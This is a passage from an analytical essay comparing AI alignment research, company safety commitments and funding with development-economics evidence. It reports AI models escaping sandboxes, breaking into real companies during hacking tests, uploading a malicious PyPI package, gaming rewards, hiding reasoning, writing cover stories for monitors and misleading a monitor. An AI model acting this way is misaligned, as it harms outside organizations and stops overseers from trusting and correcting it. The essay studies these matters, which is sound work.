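| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
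| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the best methods also improved scores on another benchmark that the agents never saw. They did better than no training in nearly all the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The later title drops the word "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures, which fairly describes what the study tested.

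For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap and the agents' best method closed 67%. On sycophancy, the figures were 12% and 26%. Anthropic's summary gives 85% for the agents and 20% for the humans on deception, but this probably compares the agents' best methods with the average human idea.

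The test favored the agents, which tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best, while the researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it scored. Selecting the highest-scoring method also exaggerates its quality. If 150 methods were equally good and each score contained random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best would look about 13 points better than it was. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved safety and passed the check for damage to other abilities, a problem that a second attempt might have solved. Chen and colleagues say they don't regard the results as a direct comparison between agents and researchers. The costs are more informative. An agent's time cost about $4 an hour and a researcher's $150, so methods for measurable failures may soon become much cheaper to find.

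In a smaller experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours and with about 2,400 training examples, they closed 65% of the gap on an audit covering all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. But the agents were working to raise their score on that audit, so the 65% probably overstates how well their model would do on a different one.

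### From one test to the next

OpenAI and Apollo Research's training against deception appeared to work far better in tests of covert action than in conversations resembling everyday use. OpenAI measured the two differently, so the results don't show exactly how much weaker the effect was in the conversations. But a company that reported only the covert action tests would give a much more favorable impression of its product than one that reported both.

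In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Seven months earlier, Kutasov and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had reported more encouraging results, but they too gave an example of poor generalization. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the blackmail test, and the model's rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training.

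Two results suggest that narrow training teaches a model to handle one kind of situation, while varied training makes it more likely to learn something that applies to several. Chen and colleagues found that methods which agents had tuned to a single benchmark didn't carry over to others. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools the model didn't need to ordinary conversations about harmful requests, and behaviour in the three dilemmas then improved faster during training.

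A method's effects also have to last through later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about how an AI should behave, then put all the models through identical alignment training. The models ended up with different values, so the documents must have affected what the models learned from the later examples. Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that the benefit of their documents persisted through reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers.

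OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports the opposite. Its researchers trained a model on documents about misaligned AIs, which made it behave worse in situations close to those documents. The effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. On more realistic tests, a model trained on documents about aligned AIs scored about the same as one trained on documents about misaligned AIs. The companies used different documents, models and later training, any of which could explain the disagreement. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other organizations may not get the same results, because details the team hasn't recorded could matter. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains last through extensive further training.

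### When a model recognizes the test

Anthropic's newest models look much safer than their predecessors on one measure, how often they go outside their sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated environment, often used for AI agents, that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. In tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

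The size of such an improvement depends partly on what counts as a failure. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which a model is given a routine task and something useful is left outside its sandbox. Recent Claude models still reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they misbehave there far less often than earlier models. Measures that require no retraining, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut how often models reached outside by up to 96%.

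Evaluation awareness makes all these rates harder to interpret. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test. If it recognizes a share a of the tests and misbehaves at a rate m in the rest, the measured rate will be

m × (1 − a).

A model that misbehaves in 30% of the situations it takes to be real, but never when it recognizes a test, will misbehave in 3% of its tests if it recognizes 90% of them. If Mythos 5 recognized none of its tests and Mythos 5.2 is no safer in situations it takes to be real, Mythos 5.2 must have recognized about 92% of its tests for the measured rate to fall from 39% to 3.1%.

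That would require the model to recognize many tests, which is possible. In testing at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figure doesn't show that the improvement is an illusion, because the model may not have believed it was being evaluated or acted on that possibility, and this was a different test. But it does mean that nobody can say how much of the improvement would remain in real use. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

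The problem has already produced a misleadingly good score. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on models' internal workings, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misalignment. The model had become much better at recognizing when it was being tested. It was also one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on imitations of the blackmail scenarios. Such training may teach a model what a test looks like as well as how to behave in one.

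Awareness of being tested may also be highest where an accurate result matters most. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. The share rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with little supervision. Such scenarios are rare in ordinary use, so they may look contrived.

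More realistic tests can make models less likely to recognize that they are being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated the work of a research assistant inside a frontier developer and found that four models did little better than chance at telling the test transcripts from real use. All four are older than the Mythos models, and a newer model may notice details they missed. Researchers can also check for test awareness while developing a method. In the experiment on Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any training that made the model more likely to recognize tests.

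### Beside the field trials

Experiments on models have higher internal validity than field trials, meaning they measure an effect more accurately in the setting they study. In the Indian graduation trial, many households that won a place didn't take it up, a problem that doesn't arise when researchers train a model. Training the same model twice on the same data can still give slightly different results, so Chen and colleagues trained three copies for each human idea. They could have trained thirty if they had been willing to pay for them.

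Safety tests measure weaker outcomes than the Busia study did. The researchers in Busia eventually measured what former pupils earned and consumed, which is close to what a donor cares about. A safety test measures what a model does in an invented situation, as a proxy for what it will do in real ones. The Busia follow-up took two decades, and nobody will follow a model for that long, because developers replace it within months.

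Proxies are particularly poor guides to rare disasters. A model that passes 3,000 realistic tests without failing could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, fail once in 1,000 uses, which is 10,000 failures a day at ten million daily uses. That may be tolerable if the failures are a chatbot's rude answers. If even one failure could be catastrophic, 3,000 passes offer almost no reassurance. To test for such a failure, testers would first have to think of the situation in which it could happen. Kutasov and colleagues accept this limit, writing that their audits cannot yet rule out scenarios in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

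Sampling is also difficult, because researchers can't draw at random from models that don't exist yet, which are the ones that worry people such as Byrnes. An economist who wants to know whether a programme will work across a country, by contrast, can draw villages at random from the whole country. Chen and colleagues used the closest available substitute and tested their methods on larger models, which would be enough if models changed only gradually with size. However, Kutasov and colleagues traced the blackmail to safety training that consisted mostly of ordinary chat, which had been sufficient until Claude began to use tools and act on its own. A method can thus work well on several generations of models and fail on the next because people use the new models differently.

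Vivalt's database at least let economists count how often results from one place predicted results in another. AI safety would benefit from a similar database, with several developers applying the same method to their own models and publishing the results, including the failures. These results would also show whether a method works as well for a company that just has to use it as for the one that invented it, a question raised by the Kenyan ministry's poor results.

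### Repeated rounds of tests

Defenders of technical work can reasonably answer many of these objections by saying that methods improve with each round of tests, so a method that fails to carry over to other situations is a reason to run more experiments. Anthropic first assessed alignment during training with the Claude 4 models, and found the blackmail problem. The company first tried a narrow remedy, saw that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in other situations, and developed a broader one. Kutasov and colleagues applied the newer techniques to every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, though they made other changes to the models' training at the same time.

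Rounds of experiments are also becoming faster and cheaper. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, nine automated researchers worked for a combined 800 hours on ways to train a model without the correct answers. They closed 97% of the gap between their starting point and a model trained on those answers, for about $18,000. Teaching at the Right Level also improved through repeated trials in India, but each trial took far longer than the 48 hours in which Chen and colleagues' agents could try more than a hundred methods.

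This answer is convincing for failures that somebody can already measure. Chen and colleagues point out that without a benchmark, their agents would have nothing to improve against. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, so each round would take days too. Capabilities are often easier to measure than alignment, so they could improve faster. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low after recent incidents, so its confidence hasn't risen with every round.

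Automated research may introduce its own errors. Chen and colleagues' monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, and none of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents could convince researchers that a dangerously misaligned model is safe, even without trying to sabotage the work. This danger is greatest where people cannot easily judge the results, and repeated rounds of research could then make everyone more confident without making the model safer.

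The Institute for Security and Technology wants developers to rely less on tests before release and more on releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use. Researchers would then measure something much closer to the outcome they care about. But they would learn about some failures only after people had been affected, and developers would have to be willing to slow or reverse a release when the results were bad.

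## What AI companies have done under voluntary promises and competition

Releasing a model in stages protects people only if the developer will stop when the results are bad. Since 2023 the leading developers have promised to take many precautions, usually with no penalty for breaking these promises. In 2025 and 2026 they sometimes held models back to their own disadvantage, but they also sometimes changed the rules that would have required this.

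### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard the files that contain the models, and publish what the models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House didn't set up a way to check whether the companies complied.

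In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company gives access to a model's files only to staff who need them. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every question, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. A company's total is the share of questions on which it earned a yes.

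The average was 52%, Wang and colleagues report. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The body of the paper gives 23%. The whole difference comes from one company, Palantir, which has full marks in the detailed scores and zero in the summary.)

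A zero means only that the researchers found no published evidence. Seven of the eight commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe its security. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. The scoring could also be generous. Meta's partnership with Thorn, a child-safety organization, earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

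Companies tended to keep the promises that benefited them. All 16 described what their models could do, which also advertises them. All 16 had joined a forum for sharing safety practices, though membership of a government consortium was enough to count. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share non-public information with the government, and only those two had tested for every risk on the White House's list. Public reporting offers the most telling comparison, because the companies had promised to publish, so not publishing counts against them. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, but only five reported their safety evaluations.

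Low cost alone did not ensure that companies kept their promises. Paying outsiders who report flaws costs a large company little and works better when people know about it, yet eight companies scored zero on that commitment. No company met the promise to help citizens understand the technology. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made images and sound so that people can recognize them, but half of them made no such material and automatically received full scores. The other eight still averaged 84%. Six of those eight sat on the committee that steers an industry standard for such marking, which suggests that companies keep a promise more readily when they already agree on what it means.

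The scores can't show that the promises changed anyone's behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better.

### Changes to companies' own rules

Frontier developers also write safety frameworks, which state the dangerous abilities they will test for and the precautions each will trigger. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes what her watchdog organization, the Midas Project, found when it tracked these frameworks.

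Companies have also promised governments that they will follow such frameworks. According to Wang and colleagues, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Gallagher writes that the major American developers promised at the summit to maintain and follow their frameworks. xAI missed its own deadline for a full framework by six months. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise and publicly verifiable. But each company wrote the rules it promised to follow, and nothing stopped it from weakening them later.

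Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that if a model reached a certain level of ability, it would either apply a particular safeguard or pause. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that it couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

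This is unusually direct evidence for the institutional argument, because the people who gave up the rule named competition as a reason. Karnofsky makes a slightly different point than Kaplan does, that a company that must pause when its own tests find a danger has a reason not to find one, much as Gujarat's auditors had a reason to report clean chimneys. That reason would weaken if someone else ran the tests, even if competition stayed just as strong.

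Other companies kept their rules but disputed what they meant. In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit didn't apply to a model made for coding. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it had classified as highly capable at hacking. Gallagher says this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Gallagher's organization campaigns on these issues and isn't neutral, but no independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

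Companies also changed what their frameworks covered. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

California and New York now require frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. Just before the Californian law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to satisfy it, which set out levels of risk but no binding safeguards. Its more detailed policy stayed voluntary. OpenAI (2026) also wrote a document for the Californian and European rules, and kept its voluntary framework as the foundation for practices that go beyond the law. If a law punishes companies for breaking promises but doesn't say what they must promise, it gives them a reason to promise less. The Californian penalty is also small, at most $1 million per violation, when Anthropic's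 annual revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion at the time.

Some changes made the rules stricter. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This public failure led the company to start rewriting a safety framework that had been in force for years. By mid-August the rewrite was under way, and OpenAI had added monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning.

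### Models that companies held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

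The decision shows that an internal test can stop a launch. But a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so Nielsen's market-supplied safety could explain this case. The sacrifice was also limited, because OpenAI still had a new model to sell. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September.

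OpenAI's slowdown in August is better evidence of restraint, because the danger was mostly to people outside the company. OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, so it expanded its tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI says it had also stopped some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and didn't restart its large paused run until 28 August.

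Anthropic didn't follow OpenAI in pausing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had insisted its own precautions were solid enough to carry on. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading developer slowed down while its closest rival refused to, which economic models of a race predict only when the danger is very high. But OpenAI also had other reasons to be careful after a public break-in, including its reputation with investors. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers on 3 September, less than a month after slowing it, and reserved the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, Axios reports.

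Anthropic had made less visible sacrifices earlier in the year. It says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it discarded three days of training in February after a model learned to game its rewards, and froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in April. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Customers would have noticed the missing features sooner than the better security, so this is evidence that the company sometimes chose safety over sales. However, the account is Anthropic's own, and it was published after the company's models had caused trouble.

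The US government imposed some of the restraint. Tech Brew reports that Anthropic withdrew two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the Trump administration ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that government vetting of new models was "not our preferred long term model".

### Staff who think the restraint is too weak

The employees and others who spoke to Mills in November said that some models the companies had built but not released hid their reasoning or wrote a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. They disagreed about what to do with the unreleased models. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. There was also debate about keeping the most capable models for internal use.

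Anthropic says that by the end of August, many of its employees and some of its senior leaders had signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI development. In September, the company's alignment lead wrote on X that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. According to OpenAI, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that the rapid rise of machine intelligence calls for "extreme caution".

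OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even at a cost. It cited a recent model whose early training it had delayed to improve security. Anthropic is right about internal models, since unreleased models broke into Hugging Face. An internal model also has no paying customers, whose complaints give a company its commercial reason to fix faults.

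Insiders have seen models that nobody else can examine, so their alarm deserves weight. Their accounts don't show how common that alarm is, because two dozen anonymous sources are a small share of two large companies and worried insiders are more likely to talk to a reporter. The accounts also don't support one route to safety over the other, since the sources describe both a technical gap, in that researchers lack methods for controlling the most advanced models, and an incentive problem, in that management may go ahead anyway.

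Executives have begun to ask for limits that bind everyone. Altman endorsed his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on development, and Anthropic wants a mechanism for "coordinated pacing" that outsiders can verify. OpenAI also promises to work with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support. These requests are sincere if the companies fear the race, but they require little of the companies until a rule exists. The draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating was also weaker than one already before Congress.

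### How Claude models broke into real companies

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own records and found three cases in which a Claude model had entered real organizations' systems during a hacking exercise. It reported them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and in September it added a fourth case and a long analysis of the causes.

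An outside firm, Irregular, had built all the exercises. In each, the model had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, so it found a real company with the same name online and took data from it. It recognized the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application, then stopped when it realized where it was.

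Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library most Python programmers install software from. Fifteen real systems installed the package in less than an hour, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run it had written that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but it then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

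Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from several points in the record with altered evidence. With clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much the same, and only unmistakable proof stopped it. Anthropic names two faults in the model, biased reasoning and recklessness, but its reports also describe several faults in the training, the test and the company's procedures. Anthropic has adopted some of the remedies below, and a government or an industry body could impose others.

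| What went wrong | Technical fix | Institutional change |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 explained away evidence and took harmful steps to finish its task | More varied alignment training | A safety standard that models must meet before risky tests |
| Anthropic left some alignment training out of Mythos 5 | More precise tests of what that training does | A rule against choosing a more usable version with worse safety scores |
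| Training tasks that rewarded cheating arrived faster than staff could check them | Better automatic checks | Certification of every task before use |
| Audits before release missed the behaviour | Exercises with mixed signals and no permitted solution | Outside auditors who design their own scenarios |
| The test environment was open to the internet | An automatic check that it is sealed | A contract that makes one party responsible for checking |
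| The instructions set no limits on where the model could look | Explicit limits in the prompt | A common standard for testing firms |
| No monitor stopped the runs | Software that blocks an action before it happens | A duty to monitor models tested without their usual safeguards |
| The break-ins went unnoticed for months | Automatic searches of old records | Deadlines for reviewing records and reporting incidents |

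Nearly every fault has both a possible technical remedy and a possible institutional one, but the two were not equally available. Engineers already knew how to check whether a machine can reach the internet, but nobody had a clear duty to do it. By contrast, no rule could have required a particular exercise that nobody had thought of, and Anthropic still hasn't found the root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

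Anthropic's decision to leave some alignment training out of Mythos 5 involved both technical and institutional failures. The company had trained two versions of the model, one with early exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible and one without. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later comparison of biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, Mythos 5 had a median score of 4, while a copy that had received more alignment training had a median of 2. A more sensitive test might have revealed the difference in time. Even without one, a rule that put the burden of proof on the less safe version would have helped, although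 a company that followed it would sometimes sell a worse product for no gain in safety.

Anthropic believes none of the four break-ins would have happened if the test environments had been sealed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* goes further and treats the break-ins as a problem with the testing supply chain, since the same vendor was involved in breaches at three developers. If that is right, one standard for testing firms could protect several developers.

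The open connection is only part of the explanation. Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate hacking test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute recorded 19 such actions across the models it tested, two of them by an OpenAI model. Sealing the environment prevents damage during a test but doesn't make the model less reckless. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

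A model's faulty reasoning can also mislead the monitor meant to catch it. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews records after the event, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Newer software that blocks actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

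The evidence was easy to find, but Anthropic didn't look for it until a competitor went public. It began its review on 23 July and found the first three incidents the next day, although the earliest dated from April. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, because its first search had missed some records. The two victims it managed to reach at first hadn't noticed anything. A legal duty to report such incidents would make disclosures that prompt other companies to check their own records routine.

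### What the public record leaves out

In its first account, in July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and was somewhat encouraged that the research model had stopped by itself. By September it had concluded that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. When it reran the research model, the model usually continued the attack. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but for six weeks anyone who relied on its first report would have blamed the test too much and the model too little.

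Outside reviewers have often had to work from material that the company chose. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's August risk report for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The reviewers saw only the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the break-ins, METR has negotiated much wider access, including to employees, who may share confidential information.

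Selective disclosure can also reverse a comparison between companies. Suppose two developers each have ten serious incidents in a year. One searches hundreds of millions of records, finds eight and publishes them all. The other hardly looks, finds two and publishes one. The more careful company will look eight times as dangerous. Public incidents therefore don't show that Anthropic's models are less safe than those of a developer that has disclosed nothing.

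Even complete records wouldn't show how competition affects safety. The few frontier developers all compete with one another, so there is no similar group of companies not under the same pressure to compare them with. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause while rivals were advancing, but nobody can observe what it would have done if the promise had bound those rivals too. When OpenAI slowed down in August, it was simultaneously dealing with a break-in, a planned share sale, government scrutiny and alarming test results, any of which might have been enough to slow it down.

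## How the alignment field ranks its priorities

Donors, universities and non-profits, like frontier developers, choose between technical and institutional work. Casper and Byrnes disagreed about whether the field devotes too much effort to alignment. Surveys record what experts consider important, grant lists show what donors pay for, and staff counts show what people work on. These can differ, so a survey of opinions can't establish where the effort goes.

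### What experts say

*Expert Survey* (2025) is the most detailed ranking, but it covers only technical work. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues produced it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 kinds of technical safety and security research, and only 53 did. They left out policy and governance to keep the survey to one kind of work.

Participants rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 to 5. The first was that solving the area's main problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The second was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues called the average scores importance and tractability, and ranked the areas by the product of the two.

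| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing models for deception and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Understanding how models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 |
| Controlling who can reach a model and how | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |

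Nine of the 15 highest-ranked areas involve evaluating models or detecting and monitoring harm. If areas were ranked by importance alone, understanding how models reason would rise from twelfth to joint first, and access control would enter the top 15 at joint third. The published ranking therefore shows what experts think a medium-sized grant could achieve soon, which is useful to a donor with $10 million but not to a government planning for a decade.

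Forecasting came first based on only three ratings of its importance, all of them 5. If one person had given it a 4, it would have come third. Participants also chose which fields to rate, and O'Brien and colleagues asked them to stick to what they knew, so many probably rated their own work. A scale of agreement also makes large differences look small. The top area's product is only 25% higher than the fifteenth area's, while trials found a far larger gap between deworming and school meals.

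Experts who rated a mixed list of measures put rules near the top. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures that developers could take would effectively reduce four kinds of risk, such as disruption of critical services. The participants included specialists in AI safety, infrastructure, democracy, weapons and discrimination. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective, 62% to 87% agreed about outside audits before release, and 66% to 75% agreed about protecting whistleblowers.

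Uuk and colleagues singled out eight of 27 measures as priorities. Only one, filtering a model's inputs and outputs, directly changes how an AI system behaves, though the audits and risk assessments on the list depend on technical tests. The 19 measures they did not prioritize include training models to be harmless, making them resist attacks and removing dangerous knowledge.

However, participants in the survey had to assume that the law would require each measure, that developers would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it. Gujarat's old audits were also legally required, but they failed because the other two conditions were missing. Participants could also easily imagine the measures working. About 98% thought outside audits were technically feasible, although Brundage and colleagues say that nobody can yet carry out the two most demanding kinds.

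The two surveys can't be combined into one ranking, because each assumes the other's problem is solved. O'Brien and colleagues asked what a technical solution would achieve once developers had adopted it, while Uuk and colleagues asked about the effect of a rule that developers were already following properly. Neither group asked whether a given sum would do more good spent on technical methods or on getting companies to use them.

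International meetings in Singapore have also produced statements of priorities, but these describe research areas without scoring them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) drew on earlier research agendas and on comments from more than 100 participants from 11 countries. An update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), had contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It excludes research on AI policy. It adds an area called "societal resilience" because incidents had increased despite efforts at prevention. This area includes patching vulnerable software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

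Yet its summary concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better ones are "not enough without stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms". On AI-made sexual images of children, it describes the science as fairly mature and adoption as the main obstacle. Casper was one of three lead writers, so the passage isn't independent support for his views. But participants from rival companies and several governments commented on the drafts, which suggests that the general point is no longer controversial.

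### Where the money goes

The largest donor to AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its September 2026 post, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion likely in 2026. These totals cover technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes training and recruitment. The post mentions a new head of AI policy work in Washington but gives no figure for policy.

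The funder gives four large AI grants as examples of its ambition, so they may not be typical. Resolution, a new alignment research organization, will get $160 million, Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years, and an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety $10 million. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, will get $68 million over three years. The first three grants are for technical research and make up about $240 million of the $308 million total.

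Open Philanthropy's public grant records don't show clearly whether it ranks technical fixes above institutional change. Its *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a list from before the funder changed its name, gives the same label to $70,000 for improving a mathematics benchmark, $5.4 million for an AI governance programme at Oxford and $2.3 million for advocacy about global catastrophes. The public database also omits some recent giving, including the $160 million for Resolution, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for people seeking grants.

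The bulletin's estimates of what 13 funders will give in 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, which counts some money twice because funders also give through one another. Several of the smaller funders favour institutional work. The Astralis Foundation pays for international cooperation and governance in Asia and Europe. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, lists staff for only one AI programme, governance. Jaan Tallinn, the founding donor of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches. Even if all the giving from these three organizations went to institutional change, it would be only a seventh of the total.

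Coefficient Giving accounts for 54% of the total, so the overall balance depends mostly on how it divides its AI money between technical and institutional work, which it doesn't publish. If it gave 10% of that money to institutional work, that would add about 5 percentage points to the institutional share for the whole group, while 40% would add about 22. Manifund's Trace database sorts grants by cause, but Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the labels and that they may be wrong. There is therefore no reliable figure for how the money divides between technical research, governance research and advocacy. The totals also exclude developers' own spending on safety, which is probably mostly technical.

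### Where people work

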